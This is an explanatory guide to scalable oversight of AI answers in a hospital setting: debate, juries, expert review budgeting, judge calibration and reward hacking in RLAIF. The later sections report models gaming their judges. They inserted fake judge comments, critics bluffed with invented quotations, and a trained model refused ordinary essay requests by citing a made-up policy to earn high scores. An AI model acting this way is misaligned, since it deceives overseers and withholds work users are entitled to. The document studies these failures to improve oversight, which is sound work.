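Debate is most suitable when the models can find evidence that the judge lacks and the dispute can be narrowed to something she can check, such as a passage, a number or one step of a calculation. It is less suitable when both sides agree on the facts but disagree about their importance, because the judge would then have to make the expert judgment she was trying to avoid.

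She should also compare debate with simply accepting the model's answers, as in the test of her own method. If the model is right more often than she picks the right side of a debate, she would do better to accept its answers by default and use the debates to decide which ones the haematologist should see.

An independent critique is a sensible place to start, since it gave Elasky's judges nearly all the benefit with fewer resources. If the manager can't settle the critic's objection, she can ask for one reply and then let the critic respond. Elasky's judges were models working on code and puzzles, so people judging medical arguments may benefit more from further turns. Carro's format of three 100-word turns per side produces about 600 words, which take a few minutes to read. But Carro and colleagues didn't compare it with other lengths, so it is only a starting point.

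The word limit should leave room for evidence. The manager could require debaters to make one main claim per turn and cite the page that supports it, with quotations from that page not counted towards the limit. She could also end the debate as soon as it reaches a claim she can check, so that a debater can't distract her by raising another issue.

The order of the arguments can also affect the verdict. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because earlier research had found that judges could favour the second speaker. They also swapped the order in which the arguments appeared. If the manager uses a model judge, she can run it once with each order and treat a changed verdict as a reason to send the question to an expert.

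### How to set up a jury

Several judges can do better than one if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three people are each independently right 61.3% of the time, their majority will be right about 67% of the time. Carro's juries scored 62.5% with simple voting and 65.3% when more confident people had more influence. Both scores were calculated from individual answers already collected, so nobody has yet tested the weighting on a new group.

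Discussion after the debate didn't make judges more accurate. In groups of two to four, their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. It is therefore better to collect each judge's verdict and confidence before any discussion, and to count those verdicts as the votes.

Forcing a jury to agree can make it less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some of them false beliefs. When the copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Copies in the minority often gave in to the majority, even when the minority was right.

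Larger juries of the same model didn't help significantly either. Seven copies are likely to share many errors, so their votes provide much less information than seven independent ones. Discussion did raise scores from 58.3% to 64.3% for seven-member juries that mixed models from a pool of five. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so the improvement can't be credited to the mix of models alone.

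For the treatment summary, the manager could ask two colleagues to read the debate and vote separately. This triples the human time, so she might do it only when she isn't confident in her own verdict. If the three reach different verdicts, she should send the haematologist the claim they disagree on rather than press for a shared answer.

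## Deciding what scarce experts should review

Debates, critics and evidence checks all send some questions to the haematologist, and together they can send more than she has time to answer. Suppose the hospital's departments receive 1,000 AI answers a month and she can review 100. The hospital could give her the answers most likely to be wrong, those whose errors would do the most harm, or a random sample. Targeted reviews prevent more harm per hour, but the hospital needs a random sample to estimate how many errors are getting through.

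### Choosing the most valuable reviews

A high chance of error is not enough to make an answer worth reviewing, because the review has to change what happens next. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

review value = (chance of error × correctability × harm) / cost of review.

Correctability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily a reviewer can put the error right. Here are three invented answers:

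| Answer | Chance of error | Correctability | Harm | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background briefing for staff | 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Recommendation to change the blood thinner | 10% | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Table of doses | 5% | 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 |

The dose table is the least likely to be wrong, but the haematologist should check it first. An error in it could kill someone, and she can compare it with the guideline in fifteen minutes. The inputs to this ranking are guesses, but doubling or halving any one of them would not change the order of review.

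Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They had inserted errors into half of the answers, and the review budget covered 144. Ranking by risk or by review value filled the budget almost entirely with wrong answers. However, ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that a program could correct from the available evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102.

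The value ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because these were often hard to correct. In one run it skipped all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, for example by applying a result to patients the trial never studied. The hospital needs the haematologist for this kind of error. Park and colleagues gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could repair, but a hospital should, since withholding it still protects the patient. The researchers also set the correctability and harm scores themselves, and no human reviewers took part.

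### Why some reviews should be random

If the haematologist finds errors in 30% of the answers a critic flagged, she still doesn't know how often the other answers are wrong. In EviSearch, most of the errors were in cells the system had not flagged. A random sample of all the answers avoids this problem because each answer is equally likely to be chosen, so the sample's error rate will on average equal the overall error rate.

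The hospital can combine random and targeted reviews if it records how it chose each answer. Suppose a critic flags 50 of the 1,000 answers. The haematologist reviews all 50, plus 50 picked at random from the other 950, and finds 15 errors among the flagged answers and one among the random picks. Each randomly picked answer represents 19 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 15 + 19 = 34 errors, or 3.4%. Dividing her 16 errors by her 100 reviews would give 16%. The estimate is still rough, because one error in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% among the unflagged answers.

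Random sampling is inefficient for measuring how well a reviewer or model judge catches rare errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 would contain two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling defects more heavily measures detection better, but the tester then has to reweight the results to describe all 1,000 items.

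### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the haematologist reviews *n* randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of this would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Reviews without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
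|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that at most 1% of the answers are wrong, she would have to use all her reviews for three months, 300 in total, on randomly chosen answers and find no errors. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6%. She should also fix the sample size in advance, because stopping whenever the figures look good will produce bounds that are too low.

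The calculation assumes that she recognises every error she reads. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), which concerns audits of online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, discusses *detection risk*, the risk that auditors miss a mistake. If the haematologist catches only 80% of errors, 300 clean reviews support a bound of about 1.25%. The bound also applies only to the set of answers she sampled from. If the hospital changes its model or starts asking harder questions, she has to start counting again.

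### Correcting a model judge's score

A model judge could grade all 1,000 answers, but the share it accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are correct, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains. The haematologist's reviews can correct this bias. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, the judge accepts a share *a* = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR), so

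*p* = (*a* − (1 − TNR)) / (TNR − FNR).

Suppose the judge accepts 93% of the answers, and her reviews show that it rejects 40% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones. Then *p* is 0.33 / 0.38, or about 87%. If the judge instead rejects only 30% of wrong answers, *p* is about 82%. The correction depends heavily on this rate, which is hard to measure when wrong answers are rare. Fiedler also warns against using one model's correction for another, because this can make the worse model look better.

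Landesberg (2025) reports in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that adjusting a cheap judge's scores with trusted labels for 5% of the answers ranked AI systems with 99% accuracy at one-fourteenth of the cost. Confidence intervals based on the unadjusted scores never contained the true value. Rankings and average scores help the hospital choose a model, but they can't show whether a particular summary is right.

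### When a specialist can only rule an answer out

Sometimes no available expert knows the right answer. Suppose a patient has unexplained bleeding, and a model must choose among five possible causes, each in a different specialty. A haematologist can say whether the cause is a clotting disorder, but if it isn't, she may not know which of the other four is right.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments. For each question, the tester picks one of the *K* options at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" only rules out that option. Because the option is picked at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

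Consider only the questions where the specialist said "no", and let *A* be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it has not chosen the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in (*K* − 1) chance that the specialist ruled out that one. The model therefore picks the ruled-out option with frequency

*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

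With five options and a *q* of 5%, the model's accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%, even though nobody has supplied a correct answer.

The random choice is essential. If specialists instead picked the options they found easiest to rule out, they would tend to pick absurd ones that the model would never choose. Then *q* would be close to zero, and a poor model would appear nearly perfect.

A rule-out also contains less information than a full answer, so matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* rule-outs, or 4.75 in the example. The method therefore saves expert time only if a rule-out takes less than about a fifth as long as a full answer, or if nobody can give the full answer.

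The researchers tested their formula on standard exam questions, using GPT-5 nano as the model. The table compares its accuracy on the full answer key with three estimates, and the figures after ± are typical standard deviations:

| Questions | Full key (%) | Sample of full answers (%) | Same number of rule-outs (%) | Full answers and extra rule-outs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
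| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |

The last column combines the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. This made the results steadier, but it could not correct for the sample of full answers on GPQA, which by chance made the model look better than it was.

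The method worked less well when the model had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time. In that case, it takes 71 rule-outs to match one full answer, according to the formula. Even with 15 rule-outs for every full answer, the estimate from the rule-outs was more than twice as uncertain as the estimate from the full answers.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama simulated the experts in these experiments by generating "yes" and "no" answers from the answer keys, so the experts never made mistakes. Mistakes by real experts would matter because the formula multiplies their effect. If 2% of the rule-outs in the five-option example wrongly excluded the correct answer, *q* would rise from 5% to 6.5%, and the model's estimated accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%.

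The method also requires questions with a fixed list of options, and it gives little information about any one answer. If the haematologist rules out the option the model chose, the manager knows the model was wrong, but if she rules out a different option, the chance that the model was right rises only from 80% to about 84%.

### Using disagreement to choose cases

The hospital can decide which answers the haematologist should see by comparing models. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use a second model to calculate how unlikely each word of the first model's answer is. Suppose the first model gives 1942, with high confidence, as the year the United States entered the Second World War. If the second model assigns a high probability to "1941", it will assign a low one to "1942", and the system can flag the answer.

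On MMLU, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 at separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Guessing would score 0.5. But on trivia questions without supporting text, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

The hospital may not have access to these word probabilities, but it can ask the second model the same question and compare the answers. In a test limited to pairs of clearly unequal models, this did about as well as the surprise signal on MMLU (0.76 against 0.75) and much better on arithmetic word problems (0.90 against 0.62). This method takes more compute because the second model has to write an answer. Asking the second model whether the first one's answer was correct did little better than guessing on MMLU.

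### When models make the same mistake

Disagreement between two models can't expose an error that both make. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a more accurate second model may therefore make disagreement a weaker signal of error.

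In a test of Colombian law, models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 90% right. The hospital sends the haematologist every question on which they disagree. In the shared-error case below, the second model is also wrong on 60 of the first model's 100 errors, and it gives the same wrong answer as the first on 87% of those 60.

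| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to the haematologist | about 187 | about 88 |
| First model's errors among them | about 97 | about 48 |
| First model's errors that nobody reviews | about 3 | about 52 |

When the models share errors, more than half of the errors get through, and the haematologist gets fewer than half as many questions. The hospital might take the drop in questions as a sign that the models are reliable. It can find these errors by having her review a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.

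A single model's disagreement with the rest can still be useful. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model had the right answer in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. But if every disagreement went to an expert, experts would also have to review every question that only one weak model got wrong.

Some disagreements also aren't worth an expert's time. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates an LLM judge's uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which expert labels can reduce, from uncertainty due to real disagreement among experts, which they can't. On a dataset of human disagreements, sending people the cases with the most reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. However, choosing the cases with the fewest existing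 labels worked just as well.

### Deferral with an audited error rate

A hospital can also let a model judge the easy cases and send the rest to people. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a model that issues a verdict if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it marks the case for human review.

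To decide how confident the judge must be to issue a verdict, Badshah and colleagues run it on questions with known answers and try different confidence thresholds. For each one, they count the mistakes among the verdicts the judge would issue and calculate an upper bound on its error rate. They choose the thresholds that let the judge decide the most cases while keeping this bound below a set limit. When the judge issues *n* verdicts with no mistakes, the bound is the same 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) as before, so a 1% limit requires about 300 verdicts without an error.

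Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because one of them may look safe by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that divides the 5% by the number of combinations tried. With 100 combinations, a 1% limit would require roughly 760 verdicts without an error.

In one example from Badshah and colleagues, with the limit set at 20%, the judge decided about 45% of trivia questions without searching. A hospital would need a far lower limit and have to defer many more cases. The researchers didn't have people review the deferred questions, so their results don't show how accurate the combined system would be. The guarantee covers the average over similar questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular patient.

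*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that gets human feedback only on the cases it defers. If the haematologist never sees the verdicts the judge issues on its own, nobody will notice when they get worse, so some of her random reviews should cover those verdicts. Whether an answer is worth deferring also depends on her backlog. A ten-minute review that makes sense on a quiet day may not justify delaying twenty urgent ones.

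An expert can cover more cases by reviewing a rule than by reviewing cases individually. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this idea to software rules for allocating donated kidneys. A hypothetical audit policy allowed each rule's recommendation to be kept, reversed or replaced with a deferral. After the audit, decisions could still be automated for 86.6% of the 20,181 kidneys for which the rules had given one. However, a wrong verdict on a single rule could affect many patients, so the rules that affect the most patients deserve the most careful review.

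### How to ask an expert a question

"Please review this summary" could take the haematologist all afternoon, and the manager would not know which parts she had examined. A bounded question names one claim, supplies the evidence and explains what depends on the answer. For example:

"The summary relies mainly on the trial by Smith. According to page 6, patients received 20 mg of the older drug a day. Is this a fair dose for patients over 75? If not, we will remove the trial and recalculate the result. Please answer yes, no or can't tell, and give your reason in one sentence."

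The haematologist can answer this in a few minutes, and the manager can use any of the three answers. A "can't tell" should never count as approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI-assisted research, under which work marked "Unable to Assess" faces the same restrictions as failed work until an audit meeting is held.

The manager should hide the model's verdict until the haematologist has given hers. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that asking people only to correct a model's output can lead to rubber-stamping. The manager should also ask the haematologist what else might change the answer, because a narrow question only covers a problem someone has already noticed. Some of the random reviews should therefore cover the whole summary.

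### Why a click proves little

Many systems have a person press "approve" before an answer goes out, but the record doesn't show how much the person read. There is some reason for concern, since a third of CoSLR's participants expressed high trust in its unchecked output. Requiring reviewers to give a reason or copy a figure from the source provides better evidence of a check, though a hurried reviewer can do either without much thought.

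A reviewer's rejection also has to stop the work. Jarmak contrasts an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, with a gate that stops it. The hospital can test its gate by submitting a summary with a known dangerous error, in a setting where it cannot reach a patient, and having the reviewer reject it. If the summary still appears in the department's approved folder, the gate isn't stopping rejected work.

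The hospital can also use planted errors to test the reviewer, if she agrees in advance but doesn't know which summaries contain them. It needs to plant a fair number, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten might still miss up to 26% of such errors, by the same calculation as for a clean sample.

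## Using the judge's verdicts to train the model

The hospital judges answers after a model has written them. The model's developer can also use a judge's verdicts during training, by rewarding the model for each answer the judge accepts. When the judge is a language model, developers call this *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

A judge that does well in a test may still fail as a reward, because training changes the answers it has to grade. Suppose a judge accepts any treatment summary that cites a large trial, even an invented one. If one summary in a hundred invents a trial, this weakness lowers the judge's test accuracy by at most one percentage point. In training, those summaries earn a full reward, so the model learns to write more of them. Once most summaries contain an invented trial, the same judge will accept mostly bad answers.

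### Picking the best of *N* answers

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale without training. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes *N* answers to a question and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest.

Suppose that true quality *G* and the judge's score *P* are both normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is *r*. Then

*G* = *rP* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*,

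where *Z* is the part of quality that the judge can't see. Choosing the highest *P* reveals nothing about *Z*, so *Z* is zero on average in the chosen answer. The expected quality of that answer is therefore *r* times the expected maximum of *N* draws, as Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove. With *r* = 0.5, the averages are:

| Answers to choose from | Judge's score for the chosen answer | True quality of the chosen answer |
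|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

With a perfect judge, the last two columns would be equal. With 100 answers, the imperfect judge yields a gain of 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.5, and matching that 2.5 would take about two million answers. The imperfect judge's own scores also overstate the improvement by more as *N* grows.

In this model, more selection always improves quality, though more slowly than it should. But quality can fall if the judge gives top scores to some of the worst answers. If 1% of summaries contain an invented trial that earns the top score, the system will choose one of them about 10% of the time when it picks from 10 summaries, 63% when it picks from 100, and 99% when it picks from 500.

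Reddy and Karmakar produced such a decline with short computer programs. One judge ran each program and the other estimated its quality from surface features. A program chosen at random scored 0.079 out of 1 on average. With 2,048 candidates, the judge that ran the programs chose ones scoring 0.831. The other judge's choices improved up to about 512 candidates, then got worse, scoring only 0.104 with 2,048.

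In a larger set of programs, the quality of the surface judge's choices levelled off instead of declining. The formula also underestimated some real model judges. Their scores correlated at only about 0.12 with true quality, but with 32 candidates their choices were worth 74% as much as a perfect judge's. Correlation over all answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge picks among the best ones, which a developer should measure directly.

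### From selection to training

Training applies more optimisation pressure than selection, because it can make the model write answers it would almost never have written before. Reddy and Karmakar cite the standard demonstration, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As optimisation against a fixed reward model continued, the reward model's scores kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell.

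Human judges can be fooled too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues) as evidence that training on human approval can reward convincing answers that are factually wrong.

### Kenton's test of debate training

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether a debate opponent could stop a model from exploiting its judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

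The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also wrote a critique of the solution before the judge voted, and its reward for the critique was the share of votes against the solution. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained another model on the true answers. In the runs that used the judge's reward, with and without debate, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

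| Reward came from | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Stayed about level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stayed about level |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. It raised peak accuracy by only two points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't fall after the peak, since a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

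When the judge worked alone, the model learned to add comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions had such comments, and eventually almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the model did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

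Slower learning may explain part of the difference. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solution writer. Both changes would delay reward hacking. They are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the debate runs reached a higher accuracy than the judge-only runs ever did, and held it. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

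Debate training also costs more, but the hospital would not have to run any debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the critic is only there to improve the reward. After training, the developer keeps the solution writer's first answer and discards the rest.

### Why the critics needed a word limit

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over.

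Kenton and colleagues combined the results for the three limits after finding that the runs behaved similarly. The experiment supports limits of up to 150 words for this judge and these problems, but doesn't show which limit is best. At 150 words, the critic was already using more bold text and emphatic language. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain, for example, why a trial's dose was unfair to elderly patients.

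The usual prompt asked the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because its reward depended on persuading the judge to reject the solution. When the researchers told the solution writer to give wrong answers, training also overrode that instruction and raised the writer's accuracy to about the usual peak. They did not test a model that had learned to deceive before the experiment, which would probably be harder to correct.

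The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began bluffing by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solution writer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solution writer reply made the weakened judge more reliable and improved the solutions, but it brought no benefit with the normal judge.

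Two attempted fixes that did not use a critic made the results worse. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions sped up the hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Asking the model to write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster. A format that makes answers easier to read may therefore be a poor choice for training, even if it helps a person checking a single answer.

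### An experiment in which critics fooled the judge

A smaller 2026 study by Wells, Velja and colleagues, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, had a less encouraging result. It trained a Qwen3-30B model on maths problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, but in the longer debates the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

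The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In four-turn debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solution writer could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted for longer, but it also came to reject more correct solutions.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the debate. The critic earned a reward only for persuading the judge to reject the solution, and it had the last word. But Kenton's main debates also had both features. Kenton and colleagues point instead to how difficult the problems were. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems, and a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find.

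The length of the critiques probably matters too. Wells's critics could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or more than 500 words, and Kenton's critics also fooled the judge before the researchers limited the length of the critiques. But the two experiments differ in models, judges, problems and training methods, so the effect of each difference is unknown. Wells and colleagues also report only one training run per setting and call their results preliminary.

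The solutions could improve while the judge got worse because the training method compares each solution's reward with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive three times as much reward on average, so the model learns to write them. But a hospital that used the same judge to filter answers would discard 70% of the correct ones.

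The type of error also matters for training. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. In their experiments, debate mainly reduced the first kind of error. They measured the quality of the verdicts but did not train on them, so they did not test whether the improvement would last once training led a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths problems and concluded that debate helps only when the judge's capability is above some threshold.

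### Rehearsing the training with best-of-*N*

Developers can look for such weaknesses before they pay for a full training run. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged them all. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the system picked the most promising solution from a growing number of candidates.

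On some programming questions, picking the solutions the judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. Also picking the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, which suggests that an ordinary critic may be enough. But in Kenton's preliminary runs, adding a critic that was not trained alongside the solution writer worked no better than using the judge alone.

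Both findings could be right, because many steps of training are much more likely to expose weaknesses than a choice among 20 solutions is. The main rehearsal also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from better critiques. If a rehearsal reveals reward hacking, the developer should change the debate before training. A rehearsal that reveals none is weaker evidence of how training will go, because training may produce tricks that none of the sampled solutions contained.

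### Judges that reason, and judges with rubrics

A developer might instead look for a judge that is harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The researchers treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train other models to follow everyday instructions.

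| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 = perfect) | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after early gains |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after early gains |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement on a fixed set of answers still failed when its verdicts were used as the reward, so agreement did not predict how well a judge would work in training. gpt-oss-120b wrote a separate rubric for each instruction, but these rubrics did not prevent reward hacking. Among the judges that did not reason, larger ones only delayed reward hacking.

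When Liu and colleagues read answers from the apparently successful models, they found that the models had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b too. For example, when a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, a trained Llama 3.1 8B model refused, claiming that a platform policy prohibited writing essays. It invented the policy's text and added a note that its refusal was correct. The researchers read about 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

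gpt-oss-120b kept giving these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about the trick. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, was fooled as well. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, it gave the small Llama model a score of 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

Models trained with small judges that had learned to reason without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fooled only the small judges. Small judges that did imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may therefore have picked up its weaknesses, so that a trick that worked on them also worked on gpt-oss-120b. If so, a developer can't treat a judge as independent just because it took no part in training.

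Changing the criteria during training may work better than giving the judge all of them at once. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a model compare pairs of its own answers on one criterion, then added another criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion received half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. This gives the model less time to exploit any one criterion before the target changes.

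On short fiction, people preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. Gains levelled off within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric but continued after 1,000 with the changing one. The method also raised scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions with physician-written criteria, by 14.6% overall and by 25.4% on the subset where physicians agreed about the criteria. This is encouraging because HealthBench is much closer to the hospital's questions than maths is. But a higher score means that answers meet more of the listed criteria, and a model can learn to do that without improving on anything the physicians left out.

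Motwani and colleagues chose comparisons partly because they expected these to be harder to exploit than scores. Kenton's result with pairs of maths solutions suggests the opposite, and Liu and colleagues also found severe reward hacking when a non-reasoning judge compared answers. The changing criteria may have helped more than the comparisons did.

### Training for answers that are easier to check

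Developers can also reward a model for making its answers checkable. In *prover-verifier training*, a model called the prover learns to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can judge correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, who found that this training also made solutions easier to check for people who had little time.

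Training a single model both to find the right answer and to explain it simply makes it less accurate, a drawback called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, which is trained only to be correct, and a translator, which turns the solver's solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper reports that this avoids the tax, and proves that training has reached a stable solution exactly when the translator's output is both checkable and faithful to the solver.

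The manager needs the translation to be faithful. If the solver recommends the wrong drug, a translator that repairs the argument without saying so, or makes it sound better, will hide the error.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model trained on a weak judge's verdicts may also become more accurate than the judge. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model labels the training examples and a stronger model learns from the labels, including the wrong ones. The hope is that the strong model will learn to use knowledge it already has without copying the weak model's errors.

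Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% if trained on true labels, the student has recovered half of the gap. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains mathematically how training can draw out what a model learned earlier. It notes that training in the 2023 experiments had to end early to keep the student from reproducing the teacher's mistakes. Training with a judge presents the same difficulty, since choosing when to stop requires some knowledge of the truth.

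In the latest results, from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models in seven days. Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. However, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".

The agents could send their ideas to a server that scored them. Trying many ideas and keeping the best is another form of best-of-*N* selection, so some of the gain may have been specific to the models and data in the test. A developer should confirm a winning method on new models and tasks before relying on it.

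### Noticing reward hacking without an answer key

A developer training a model to write treatment summaries would see the judge's scores rise whether or not the medical content improved. Testing the model on new questions with the same judge would do little to reveal the difference. In Kenton's experiment, the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems was smaller when the rewards came from the judge than when they came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific.

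The developer can start by reading a few dozen answers, which takes little effort. It should look for comments addressed to the judge, praise for the answer within the answer, unexplained refusals, and an unusual structure that keeps recurring. It should also read the judge's explanations. If they become shorter or merely repeat the answer, as they did in Kenton's runs, the judge may have stopped checking. These checks would miss subtler learned behavior, such as leaving out trials that contradict the model's recommendation.

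Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which takes no part in training, as the correct answers. If this judge disagreed with the training judge, that would be a useful warning. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, since Liu's models fooled two stronger judges that had not supplied their rewards. A judge from a different developer might make different mistakes, but the trick worked on both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, which come from different developers.

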